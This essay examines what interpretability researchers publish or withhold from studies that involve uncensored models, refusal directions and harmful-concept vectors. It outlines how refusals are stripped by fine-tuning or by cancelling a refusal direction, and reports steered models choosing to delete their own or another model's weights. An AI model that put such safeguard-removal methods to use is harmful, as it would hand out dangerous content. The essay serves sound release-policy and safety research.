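# Publishing measurements from uncensored models and harmful-concept vectors: what researchers release, what they withhold and who reviews it

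## What are uncensored models and concept vectors, and why do researchers make them?

Interpretability researchers look inside an AI model to learn how it works, while ordinary testing examines only its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanistic branch of this research as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. Much of the interest comes from safety, because researchers hope that knowing the mechanisms will help them catch and control behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

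Some of this research depends on materials that its authors may hesitate to release. An *uncensored model* is a version of a language model whose trained refusals someone has removed, so that it answers requests the original would decline. Companies keep a similar *helpful-only model* in-house, which they train to follow instructions without training it to refuse. A *concept vector* is a list of numbers that represents a concept inside a model. Adding it to the model's internal state while the model runs pushes the model toward that concept, which can be harmless, such as bread, or harmful, such as deception.

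Researchers usually make uncensored models and concept vectors as tools for measuring something, but other researchers like to receive them along with the results so that they can check the results. Everything a study produces besides its text (weights, vectors, prompts, code, transcripts) is called an *artifact*, and other people can use some artifacts to do harm.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

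A language model reads text as *tokens*, each a word or part of one, and predicts the next token. It processes the tokens through a series of *layers*. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called *activations*, which change with the text. It computes them using its *weights*, which are numbers learned in training that stay the same whatever the model reads. Gemma3-27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, has 62 layers and 5,376 activations per token at each layer.

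The *residual stream* is what one layer passes to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to an information highway. Each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later ones, as does anything a researcher adds by hand.

### A vector for "bread"

To get a concept vector, a researcher runs the model on texts that involve the concept, averages the activations, does the same for a comparison set, and subtracts the second average from the first. Features common to both sets, such as grammar, chat formatting and being phrased as a question, mostly cancel, leaving a vector that points toward the concept. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) lists this difference of means as the most widely used method. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes an earlier technique with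 a cruder comparison, a single pair of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate".

For "bread" the usual recipe is lopsided. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at the last token before the reply. Then the researcher repeats this with 100 unrelated words in place of "bread" and subtracts their average:

v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h over the 100 baseline words

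Here h is the residual stream at one chosen layer. *Concept injection* then adds a multiple of v back into the same layer while the model works on some other text:

new h = h + α · v(bread)

The number α is the injection strength. Suppose one of the 5,376 entries is 3 for "bread" and averages 1 over the baseline words. The vector's entry is then 3 − 1 = 2, and an injection at strength 4 adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the matching entry of the model's internal state. The later layers compute from this altered state, though the word "bread" appears nowhere in the text and the weights have not changed.

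An injected vector may have no visible effect at low strength, and it garbles the output at high strength. Researchers are also somewhat unsure what any given vector represents in the model, since it may carry more than the concept its maker intended.

The same arithmetic can be applied to harmful concepts. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who found a direction for pain in open-weight models. When they added that direction, fine-tuned models chose a button described as deleting a user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights in 50% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without it.

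### Lindsey's experiment

A model's answers about its inner states are hard to check. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can convincingly describe an inner state it doesn't have. Injecting a concept vector partly solves this problem, because the experimenter knows which state they put there.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, built a test on that idea at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He told the model in a prompt that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" On injection trials, he added the vector for one of 50 words, such as "bread", from just before the question until the end of the answer. On control trials, he added nothing.

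An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the word. The last condition excludes answers in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. In one failed trial, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of describing its normal state, and then remarked that this was odd.

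Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the test, succeeded on only about 20% of trials even at the best setting, a strength of 2 at a layer roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Its successes are still hard to explain as guessing, because the production models gave no false positives in 100 control trials, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Lindsey tested whether injecting any vector makes a model more likely to answer yes, which could explain its yes answers without introspection. With the same vectors injected, the model did not say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

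Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this point further with two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They replicated the effect with no false positives in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But under one strong injection, Qwen also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and 16.3% of its coherent answers agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Those rates were below the detection rate at the layers they went on to study. At many other layers, the model was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. The bias toward answering yes is therefore real and probably explains some of the detections at some layers.

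### Four measures

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) splits Lindsey's single success score into separate quantities. A second language model classifies each answer.

| Measure | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | P(detect, given injection) | The share of injection trials in which the model reports an injection |
| False positive rate | P(detect, given no injection) | The share of trials without injection in which it reports one anyway |
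| Detection with correct naming | P(detect and identify, given injection) | The share of injection trials in which it reports an injection and names the right concept |
| Naming after a forced "yes" | P(identify, given a forced "yes" and injection) | The share of injection trials in which it names the concept after researchers have written the start of its answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought" |

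A detection rate means little by itself. Gemma3-27B in its raw form, before the later training that turns it into a chat assistant, reports an injection in about 40% of injection trials. It also reports one in 42.3% of trials without any, so it distinguishes nothing. The chat version, at its best setting, averages 38.2% over 500 words with no false positives, which looks like a slightly worse score and is a far better one. (The average hides a wide spread: 100% for garlic, 0% for silk.)

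Naming the concept needs its own column because it is easier to explain than reporting that something has happened. Adding a bread vector to a late layer should make the model produce the word "bread". To report that something has happened, the model has to detect that its state does not fit the text it is reading. A model can also report an injection but name the wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald counted 4,733 trials in which Qwen did this, and its guess was "apple" in 74.8% of them.

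Researchers still disagree about what it means for a model to detect an injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately, but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity and then report it. The four measures make results comparable across models, including models whose refusals have been removed, but they do not settle that question.

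### Why remove the refusals?

Companies train chat models to decline harmful requests. Macar and colleagues suspected that the same training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a model might answer the injection question with a stock line that it is only a language model, and the trial would count as a miss regardless of what had happened in the model's activations.

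Lindsey had already suggested that a "refusal impulse" might hide some successes, and found that some older Claude models tended to decline the task. Their helpful-only variants did better in some cases, though several also reported injections that had not occurred.

Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which the model had coherently answered "no". They used a technique called the logit lens, which translates the activations at a middle layer into the words the model would be most likely to produce if the computation stopped there. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials, but the late layers then suppressed them. On unrelated questions, injection *lowered* the same odds, so a general drift toward "yes" does not explain the pattern.

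The obvious test is to remove the refusals and ask the model again. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusals in chat models depend largely on a single direction in the activations, the *refusal direction*. Refusal removal cancels that direction's influence, so the model declines far fewer requests but keeps most of its other abilities.

Macar and colleagues compared Gemma3-27B before and after this change, with ordinary English words as the injected concepts. At an injection strength of 2, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the rate at which the model both detected a concept and named it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

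That is a large effect, but the choice of strength makes it look somewhat larger. Macar and colleagues used strength 2 because the altered model loses coherence at higher strengths. The unaltered model does best at strength 4, where it reaches the 38.2% detection rate mentioned above. Compared with that rate, the gain is about 26 points instead of 53, and the altered model now gives false alarms. The model also did not get better at naming what it detected. It named the right concept in about 43% of its detections before the change and 38% after. It improved at reporting that something was there, as one would expect if a habit of denial had been suppressing its reports.

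The team repeated the comparison on four smaller or similar-sized models: Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They approximated detection by the model's relative preference for "yes" over "no" rather than grading full answers. The gap between detection and false positives widened in every model, so the direction of the effect looks fairly reliable. Its size is much less certain. At each model's best setting, the improvement ranged from 14.6 points for OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 for Gemma3-27B on the same approximate score, but these peaks were picked from many combinations of layer and strength, each with only ten control trials. OLMo's average gain at strength 2 was negligible.

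Because any disturbance to a model might make its answers less guarded, they also ran a control that cancelled a random direction of matched magnitude instead of the refusal direction. In most settings, detection was then no better than in the untouched model. Detection also rose when models were trained with rewards for affirming inner states and refusal was left in place, which is further evidence pointing to denial as the obstacle.

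How refusal removal produces the gain is less clear. Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma3-27B to a set of internal features that promote a default answer of "no", and to earlier features that switch those off when something unusual enters the residual stream. The default "no" survives refusal removal. The researchers suggest that removing refusal may let evidence of an injection reach the answer by other routes.

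Trained denial cannot fully explain why models don't report their states. Ferrara injected the pain direction into three open-weight models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked what had changed. The models almost never named pain, even though a simple classifier reading their activations could tell injected pain from injected sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Ferrara also tested versions with an add-on that removes the trained denial of feelings. The add-on shifted the smaller Qwen model's answers toward a non-emotional option, even in runs with no injection, and did not make the model name the state. This result does not overturn the earlier experiment, because the two used different concepts and models, asked the question at different times, and Ferrara's add-on targets denial of feelings rather than refusals in general. But it does make it risky to assume that removing refusals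 would get every silent model to report a state it had not mentioned.

These numbers are useful for judging how far to trust a model's account of itself. If the habit of denial hides an ability, tests on ordinary chat models underestimate that ability, and only a comparison with an altered model will show by how much. The concepts Macar and colleagues injected were common, non-sensitive words. But they also released their altered Gemma3-27B, and the change that raised its detection rate to 63.8% also makes it answer harmful requests. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that such methods carry a dual-use risk. Researchers need that model to rerun the measurement exactly, but it would work equally well for someone who only wants the harmful answers.

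## How much harm does releasing each artifact add?

A study that produces an altered model like Macar and colleagues' also produces other artifacts, which carry different risks. The table lists the artifacts from least to most useful to someone who wants harmful answers, ending with the uncensored model itself. File sizes are for Gemma3-27B at two bytes per number.

| Artifact | What a stranger can do with it that the row above does not allow | Size | Can the researcher recall it? |
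|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate rates | Learn that an effect exists and how strong it is | A few numbers | No, and there is rarely a reason to |
| Transcripts | Read whatever harmful answers the model gave | Kilobytes to megabytes | The original, but not copies or models trained on them |
| Source prompts | Put the same requests to other models, including closed ones | Kilobytes | Hardly, since anyone can retype them |
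| Code | Repeat the procedure on other open models, including later ones | Kilobytes | Hardly, since others copy and adapt it |
| Harmful-concept vector | Push one particular model toward the concept without computing anything | About 11 KB | Hardly, since the file fits in an email |
| Refusal direction | Switch off most refusals in that model | About 11 KB | Hardly, and anyone with the model can recompute it |
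| Uncensored weights | Ask for harmful answers at once, with no knowledge of interpretability | About 54 GB | The hosting site can delete them, but downloaded copies keep working |

The order is not a strict ranking by danger. An uncensored Gemma3-27B is a single model that will soon be outdated, whereas the code that made it may work on next year's models. Most transcripts are dull, but if one contains a correct answer to a dangerous question, anyone who reads it has that answer without needing a model. Transcripts can also become training data. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies 559 datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that leave out refusals or include harmful text. People use such datasets to train models not to refuse.

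For anyone who can run Gemma3-27B and alter its activations, the refusal direction is nearly equivalent to the uncensored weights, though it takes up about five million times less space. That person could also compute the direction without help. The weights mainly add convenience, which matters because it lets people use an uncensored model without knowing how models work internally.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a component from making it accessible. Posting a file makes it available, but people also need the hardware, skill and documentation to use it. Running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight data-centre GPUs at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers, while an 8-billion-parameter model runs on a personal computer. Uncensored weights for the larger model would therefore reach far fewer people directly, although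 some of them could rent the hardware or offer the model to others as a service.

A harmful-concept vector is the hardest artifact to judge. It contains no instructions and cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. It works only on the model it came from, so a vector for Claude is of little use to outsiders, who cannot access Claude's activations. If a team made the vector with the same simple method used for the concept "bread", anyone with the same open model could make their own, and publishing it would save them very little work.

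A vector made from texts that experts selected on one dangerous subject is more worrying, because an outsider may not be able to repeat the selection. A vector that captures the model's recognition that a request is harmful is also more worrying, because pushing the model away from that concept might weaken its refusals. If it did, the vector would work as a refusal direction. A reviewer can't tell this from a label like "harmfulness vector", so someone has to test the vector's effect on refusals.

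### The argument from marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm if released − expected harm if withheld

The last term is rarely zero, because people who want the artifact may have substitutes. Supporters of release therefore argue that if thousands of uncensored models are already online, one more from an interpretability team changes almost nothing, and withholding it only makes the team's results harder to check.

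In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tried to count the uncensored models already available as substitutes. His program searched Hugging Face for model repositories whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025, it had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. The search would miss uncensored models that weren't labelled with any of its keywords. It probably also included some models that still refuse requests, because "roleplay" was one of the keywords.

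The download total is 43.1 million, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hugging Face counts another download when the same person fetches a model onto a new machine, so nobody knows how many people the total represents.

To check whether the models were uncensored, Sokhansanj tested 20 of them and 5 unmodified models on 50 prompts. His program chose the 20 by ranking the candidates within each model family, favouring large and recent ones, so they are not a random sample. Nearly all the prompts were plain requests with no trick to get around a refusal. GPT-5 graded the answers. On 300 answers that Sokhansanj also graded, its grades matched his 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied.

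The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Size made no consistent difference: a model with about 14 billion parameters came sixth, ahead of many larger ones. Removing the refusals did not seem to break the models either, since only about 3% of their answers were errors or nonsense. (The unmodified average owes a good deal to one poorly guarded model, which complied 39% of the time.)

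The 80% compliance rate includes partial compliance and doesn't measure whether the instructions would work, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were dangerous. Some of the prompts asked for political speech that Chinese rules restrict, which many readers elsewhere would not consider harmful. But compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75% for requests in the category that includes fraud and manipulation. The study is therefore good evidence that compliant models are easy to find, but it provides only weak evidence about what they enable people to do.

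In January 2026, the journal published a correction to the study. The author asked to add text and a reference to the background section, according to the summary in Future Internet's *Volume 18, Issue 1* (2026). The summary lists no change to the counts or test results.

The top five accounts supplied 60.6% of downloads, and the top twenty supplied 85.8%. (The abstract gives the first figure for the top 5% of accounts, apparently by mistake.) This concentration partly supports release, because an upload from an unknown account will probably attract little notice. But Sokhansanj suspects that users prefer providers with established reputations, which a well-known laboratory has before its first upload.

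### Later counts, and what criminals do

In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that over 6,000 models on Hugging Face had been altered through the refusal direction, up from about 600 in 2024. The number has grown partly because automated tools now do in minutes what used to take an expert. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can do it. His company sells safety testing, so he benefits from alarm, and such a laptop could handle only a small model. But the general trend is hard to dispute. Sokhansanj cites a team that used 2024 technology to strip most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

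These counts measure different things. NPR's covers models whose refusals were removed by one particular method, while Sokhansanj's covers any model that matched his keywords. Lin and colleagues mapped which models and datasets derived from which others, then trained a classifier to spread the label "uncensored" from known examples to their relatives. Their total of 11,598 includes base models that nobody trained to refuse, among them one with nearly 20 million downloads. The three numbers therefore shouldn't be read as a growth curve, but by each count there are thousands of uncensored models.

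Lin and colleagues also looked for services that people had built on these models. Of the 188 web-based AI applications they checked, 52 used uncensored models, and they found 229 more applications on GitHub. The web services offered erotic role-play, unrestricted chat, help with hacking and malicious code. Some of the sexual material involved children. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

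The researchers found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced users were showing newcomers how to build cheap alternatives to the chatbots that criminals sell to one another.

This evidence shows that criminals use uncensored models, but not how much crime the models cause. Thirty-two listings is few, and much of the role-play business is legal. The harm the models add also depends on what criminals could use instead. A criminal without an uncensored model can try to trick an ordinary chatbot, and NPR reports that people have used chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence.

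There is even less evidence on terrorism. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, reported the claim, which may have been a boast. Better evidence will be hard to get because people run these models on their own computers, where the developers cannot see their prompts.

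### Where the argument weakens

The argument for release is strongest for small, old models. An uncensored version of a year-old chat model is one of many available, including newer and better ones. The altered Gemma3-27B that Macar and colleagues released nearly fits this description. Google's Gemma models made up 4.2% of the uncensored repositories that Sokhansanj dated before March 2025 and 11.9% of those dated after.

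Releasing an uncensored version of a newly capable model can add more harm, because the thousands of existing uncensored models may be unable to do what it can do. An existing model is a substitute only if it is as capable as the new one and also complies with harmful requests, and a count of repositories shows only how many models comply. NPR, citing the International AI Safety Report, puts open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. It also reports that closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos have begun to write code that exploits software vulnerabilities. If the gap holds, open models will reach a similar level within about a year, and the first uncensored version of such a model will add much more harm than another uncensored version of an older one.

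Malicious code is the area where a weaker model can already contribute. In Lin and colleagues' tests, uncensored models answered 89% of malware requests without refusing, the highest rate of any category. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of those answers at 4.64 out of 5 on average, but its rating does not show that the code ran. In a demonstration that Sokhansanj cites, a team had an uncensored model write basic malware, then had a more capable, guarded model refine it into ransomware. The uncensored model needed only enough skill to write the first version, which the better model would have refused to write. Comparing an uncensored model with the best guarded one may therefore understate its risk, since an attacker can use both.

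Removing refusals may matter less in biology, at least for some models. NPR reports early research in which models gave harmful information less often after developers filtered material on making biological weapons out of the training data. Removing refusals can't make a model reveal something it never learned. Releasing the uncensored weights of a filtered model might therefore add little biological risk, while releasing a dataset that restored the missing knowledge could add a lot. An unfiltered model relies more on refusals to withhold such information, so removing them matters more. A compliance rate can't distinguish these cases, because a model can comply and still give wrong answers. Distinguishing them requires testing whether the answers are correct and, ideally, whether they help someone more than a search engine would.

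The argument also weakens when nobody else has made the artifact. With uncensored weights, others may soon make their own. Sokhansanj found that new uncensored models tended to appear in waves after major open releases, which suggests that people have the process ready. A team that publishes an uncensored version on the first day may give strangers access days or weeks earlier than they would otherwise have had it. But if a vector is built from unusual expert data, there may be no community of hobbyists about to produce the same thing.

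Measurements published by a researcher can also help people choose an uncensored model. Someone choosing among the thousands available has to guess which ones work and which contain something malicious. A paper that measures how often a particular version complies with harmful requests, and confirms that it kept its other abilities, removes much of that guesswork, even if it wasn't meant as a product review. A team can reduce this effect by leaving out harmful-compliance scores that it doesn't need to answer its research question.

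More generally, the marginal-risk argument can justify every release in a series. Suppose a team will publish anything that makes a harmful task no more than 5% easier than it already is. After twenty such releases, each judged against the one before, the task could be more than two and a half times as easy (1.05^20 ≈ 2.65). The figures are invented, but each release does become part of the baseline for judging the next. Measuring against a fixed date would prevent this, but it would also make the latest team answerable for everything others had published since. A sensible compromise is for a team to ask what would happen if every team in its position followed the same rule.

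### Openness and irreversibility

Withholding artifacts can also hinder legitimate work. NPR's sources mention cybersecurity researchers who need models that won't refuse and police who might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. A defender who cannot get a model to produce an attack has trouble testing a defence against it. Interpretability researchers need the artifacts too. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a locally run model stays available and unchanged, while a company can change or withdraw the model behind its own service. Outsiders also cannot inject a vector into a model whose activations they can't access.

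Some people object to the withholding itself. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models will lock in existing power structures. This worry is worth considering, since AI companies do keep helpful-only models for themselves. But the argument is mainly about who should have capable models, and it gives no particular reason to publish a concept vector for a weapon.

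One argument for withholding an artifact is that a team can still publish it later, whereas a team that publishes first can't rely on taking the files down if something goes wrong. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the 11,598 uncensored models they studied, or roughly 3,800, had spread from Hugging Face to five other leading platforms. To withdraw one of these, its maker would have to track down copies on several sites, as well as those on private computers. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the 11,598 as not suitable for all audiences, and the researchers say it intervenes only when users report a model.

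The fact that a release can't be undone should matter most when the artifact is new. The team then knows least about how people will use it, and a wrong guess would do more harm than if hundreds of equivalent models were already in circulation, when waiting would protect nothing. Delaying the release of a new artifact has some value even when the expected harm looks small, because the team can use the time to test what the artifact does, and others may publish an equivalent before the team decides.

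Defenders' needs are a reason to give them access, which does not require posting the files for everyone. *Gated access*, in which people apply and someone approves them, can serve a security company or a police force. It works less well for independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them, who also have the fewest other ways to get the artifact.

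## What have research teams released, and what have they held back?

Research teams have no common rule for deciding which artifacts to publish. Six teams that worked on open models between 2023 and 2026 all published their main measurements but differed on nearly everything else. One withheld almost everything except its results, while another published its code, prompts and settings in full. Two of the six started from much the same argument about risk but reached opposite decisions.

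### A model that stayed private

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2-Chat was among the most capable chat models with public weights. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) asked whether its safety training would survive once outsiders had the weights. They fine-tuned the model until it stopped refusing, using one GPU and less than $200.

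AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, includes 24 variations on how to make a bomb but none about large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. To test the altered model more broadly, the team built a second set of 783 questions in seven categories, including hacking, hate and misinformation. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of these questions and the altered model refused 5. A person read all of the altered model's answers, because the automatic count searched only for stock phrases and could miss refusals worded differently. On two tests of general ability, the altered model scored about as well as the original.

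Lermen and colleagues published these rates, the cost, the general technique and some sample answers under a content warning, and they offered the 783 questions on request. They withheld the weights and took precautions against theft because somebody might misuse the model directly. They also withheld the training data and the exact method because somebody might repeat the work and misuse the copy.

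Lermen gave fuller reasons in a blog post, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*. He thought the risk of direct misuse was low, partly because other people had released uncensored versions of Llama 2 while the team was working, and these complied with most of the harmful requests the team tried on them. This is the usual marginal-risk argument for release, but the team kept its weights private.

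The team may have withheld its model because it had altered the largest and newest chat version, while most of the public versions came from the base model. Releasing it would also have undermined the team's message. Lermen urged Meta to reconsider publishing powerful models because nobody can recall weights once they are released.

A policymaker doesn't need to run an uncensored model to understand that someone can make one for less than $200. Lermen wrote that the basic concept, cost and results made the point convincingly. A team that wants to persuade people can withhold more than a team that wants other researchers to build on its work.

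The team may have been less strict in practice. Lermen wrote in his post that the team had decided not to release the weights "publicly or privately" to anyone outside the group. In the comments, a reader suggested comparing the altered model's activations on requests the original had refused and requests it had allowed. A reply, apparently from Lermen, asked whether the reader had a background in interpretability and offered access. The offer was reasonable, but it amounted to gated access with one person deciding in a comment thread. It is unclear whether the reader accepted.

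Other readers disagreed about whether the team had published too much or too little. One had found the same weakness but kept quiet, thinking it wrong to publicise a problem without offering a solution. Another's team planned to show its results privately to politicians. A third wanted the 783 questions made public because they thought AdvBench was badly flawed and safety researchers needed something better. The apparent author replied to the critics that he had asked a good number of people whether publishing would add danger, and had concluded that someone needed to show that safety training could be undone.

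One reader asked what a criminal would gain from the altered weights, since someone who wants ransomware can invent an innocent pretext and ask an ordinary chatbot. The reader later agreed that pretexts work less well for requests that are hard to disguise, such as how to make anthrax. The value of withholding an uncensored model therefore depends on what its users would ask for, which a refusal rate averaged over seven categories does not show.

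The figures also changed after the first announcement. In the post, Lermen reported that the original model refused 618 of the 783 questions and the altered model refused 3. In the paper, the counts were 744 and 5. The altered model's refusal rate was below 1% in both. An outsider who asked for the questions could recount the original model's refusals, but only the team could recount the altered model's.

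### From a withheld method to a published one

Six months after Lermen's team withheld its method, Arditi and colleagues published an easier way to get a similar effect. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), a blog post that preceded their paper, they reported that cancelling the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals in chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested 100 harmful requests, counted the refusals and used another model to classify whether each answer was safe. Adding the direction while models processed harmless requests made them refuse. For example, one model declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful".

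This team released far more than Lermen's had. It explained the method in full, printed sample answers and posted the code for reproducing the main results. Alongside the code, it posted the refusal directions for five small chat models and those models' answers to harmful prompts, with a content warning.

Arditi and colleagues argued that disclosing their method introduced no new risk because earlier work had shown that people could cheaply train the refusals out of open models, and because the base versions of all the models they studied, which had never had safety training, were already public. The earlier work they cited included a paper by Lermen's team, which had withheld its method so that others could not easily copy it. Arditi's team used that paper's published result to help justify releasing a simpler method. Each release was defensible compared with what had come before, but the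 second undid much of the protection that Lermen's team had tried to keep.

The argument also had a gap, because the team called its method "even simpler and cheaper" than the earlier ones, and a cheaper method adds risk if cost or skill had been holding anyone back. By June 2024, the team had softened its claim, saying that the method made the job slightly easier but did not substantially change the risk of releasing open models.

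NPR's report of a tenfold rise in models altered this way suggests that the method's ease did matter. The report doesn't show how much harm followed, and people would have made some of those models by older methods anyway. Other researchers had found similar directions for harmfulness before Arditi's team, so someone else would probably have found this use for them soon.

The release also helped research. Macar and colleagues used the published method to remove refusals from Gemma3-27B so they could compare the model before and after. Without it, they would have had to develop their own method or use a less precise one, and their results would have been harder to compare with other people's.

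### A warning and public code

Macar and colleagues published nearly everything needed to repeat their experiments: the 500 everyday words, the layers and injection strengths, the prompts, the instructions for the model that graded the answers, and the code. They list no altered weights among them, but anyone with the original Gemma3-27B could use the public method to make a similar uncensored model.

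The researchers warn that their methods could be used to get around refusals and, less obviously, to make a model's accounts of its inner states more convincing without making them true. Such accounts could mislead a company or regulator that relied on them to oversee the model.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes another way to raise the detection rate besides removing refusals. The team trained a vector that stays on while the model runs. It raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on 100 words that the team had not used in training, with no false positives. This gain was larger than the one from removing refusals, though the injection strength was different. A team that only needs a model to report injections more readily might therefore be able to release a vector like this and withhold the uncensored weights.

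Such a vector still needs checking. Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections and found that the models' refusals weakened as a side effect. Citing this work, Macar and colleagues recommend that anyone who strengthens this ability also measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. This rule is useful for release decisions because it applies even when every word in the experiment was harmless.

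Their advice on publication is harder to apply, because they recommend "separating interpretability analyses from intervention artifacts" without explaining what that involves. The plainest reading is that a team should publish its measurements and explanations freely, and decide separately whether to release anything that changes a model's behaviour, such as altered weights or a trained vector.

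On that reading, the team followed its own advice only in part. It lists no altered weights among its public materials, but it put all its experimental code in one repository, which seems to include both the code for analysing a model and the code for altering one. The team may have meant something narrower, such as keeping conclusions about ordinary models separate from results obtained by altering them.

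Publishing the code is fairly easy to defend. The method for removing refusals had been public for about two years, uncensored Gemma models were already common, and other researchers need the code to repeat the measurement. But in its statements on ethics and responsible use, the team warns about the risk without giving these or any other reasons for accepting it, so the statements offer little help to another team facing a harder decision.

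### A pain direction that anyone can rebuild

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg released the direction for pain that made fine-tuned models choose destructive buttons, along with comparison directions for sadness and fear. They also released *adapters*, small sets of weights added to a model to change its behaviour. One removes a Qwen model's trained denial of feelings.

Ferrara used these artifacts to test whether the models could report the pain state. He used the released directions for the largest model he tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, he rebuilt the directions from the original team's recipe and compared them with the released files. The cosine similarity was 1.0000 for the pain direction and 0.9999 for the other two, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

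This is strong evidence that withholding a vector protects very little once a team has published how to make it. The files saved Ferrara some work and let him check his own against them, but he could have run the Llama experiments without them. To prevent others from obtaining such a vector, the team would have had to withhold the method or the texts it uses, which would also have made the result much harder to question.

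Another group argued publicly that the direction represents pain as a topic and has nothing to do with harm to the model itself, and released a version of Qwen3.5-4B with the direction removed. When Ferrara tested this, his measurements supported the original interpretation in some early and middle layers and contradicted it in the late ones. Other people had to run the direction, or a faithful copy of it, through models because reading the original paper could not have settled the dispute.

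The pain direction seemed to switch off a model's reluctance to do harm, which is a risk with any harmful-concept vector, so Ferrara also measured how much it overlapped with the refusal direction. He cautioned that overlap alone would not prove that the two work through the same mechanism. The measurement needs only the two vectors, so a team could make it before releasing a harmful-concept vector, then test directly whether that vector changes how often the model refuses.

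He mainly released the tests he had built, so that others could study the same question in future models. The tests are not tied to one model, so they will probably stay useful longer than the pain direction.

### Withholding the prompts

Two other teams published code but withheld some or all of their prompts. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) examines how much harmful text a model can still reach when its answer continues in different ways. It released its code, the categories of behaviour it tested and its aggregate results, but withheld the full attack prompts, their templates and the attack records, citing the release norms of JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful test requests. *RepIt* (2025), which presents a method for isolating single concepts in a model's activations, published its code but withheld its prompts on weapons of mass destruction until it could offer them through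 gated access, citing the protocols of another project, WMDP.

Withholding prompts while releasing code can seem like the wrong choice, since code can outlast any one model and a determined person can often write new prompts. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* reports using only open models and public test requests, so that anyone can rerun the experiments without paying for access to a closed model. Anyone who does so will produce new attack records. An exact repeat is harder without the missing templates, but people can still write substitutes.

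Withholding the records still has some value because it stops people who would only copy and paste a working attack, and they probably outnumber those willing to run an experiment. It also keeps the text out of public datasets that people might use to train models. Withholding helps most when the prompts contain specialist knowledge that a stranger could not easily supply, and least when they rephrase requests that are already public.

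The same team recommends gated release for attack records. This would give other researchers more access than withholding the records completely, provided that someone reviews applications. A team of students or independent researchers may have nobody to do that two years after the paper appears, when its members have moved to other jobs.

### Individual habits

These decisions do not follow a shared norm. The two teams that cite a precedent cite different ones, while Lermen's, Arditi's and Macar's teams justify their choices by their own view of the risk. Teams commonly publish their overall rates, warn about misuse and put a content warning on harmful text, but these practices do not cover what to do with the weights.

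A study's purpose seems to explain what its team released better than the danger of its artifacts does. Lermen's team wanted to warn policymakers and withheld its tools. Arditi's and Macar's teams wanted to understand a mechanism and released theirs. These choices make sense from each team's point of view, but an uncensored model can be misused regardless of why it was built. One team could release a model while another withholds an equally capable one because the first is writing for interpretability researchers and the second for policymakers.

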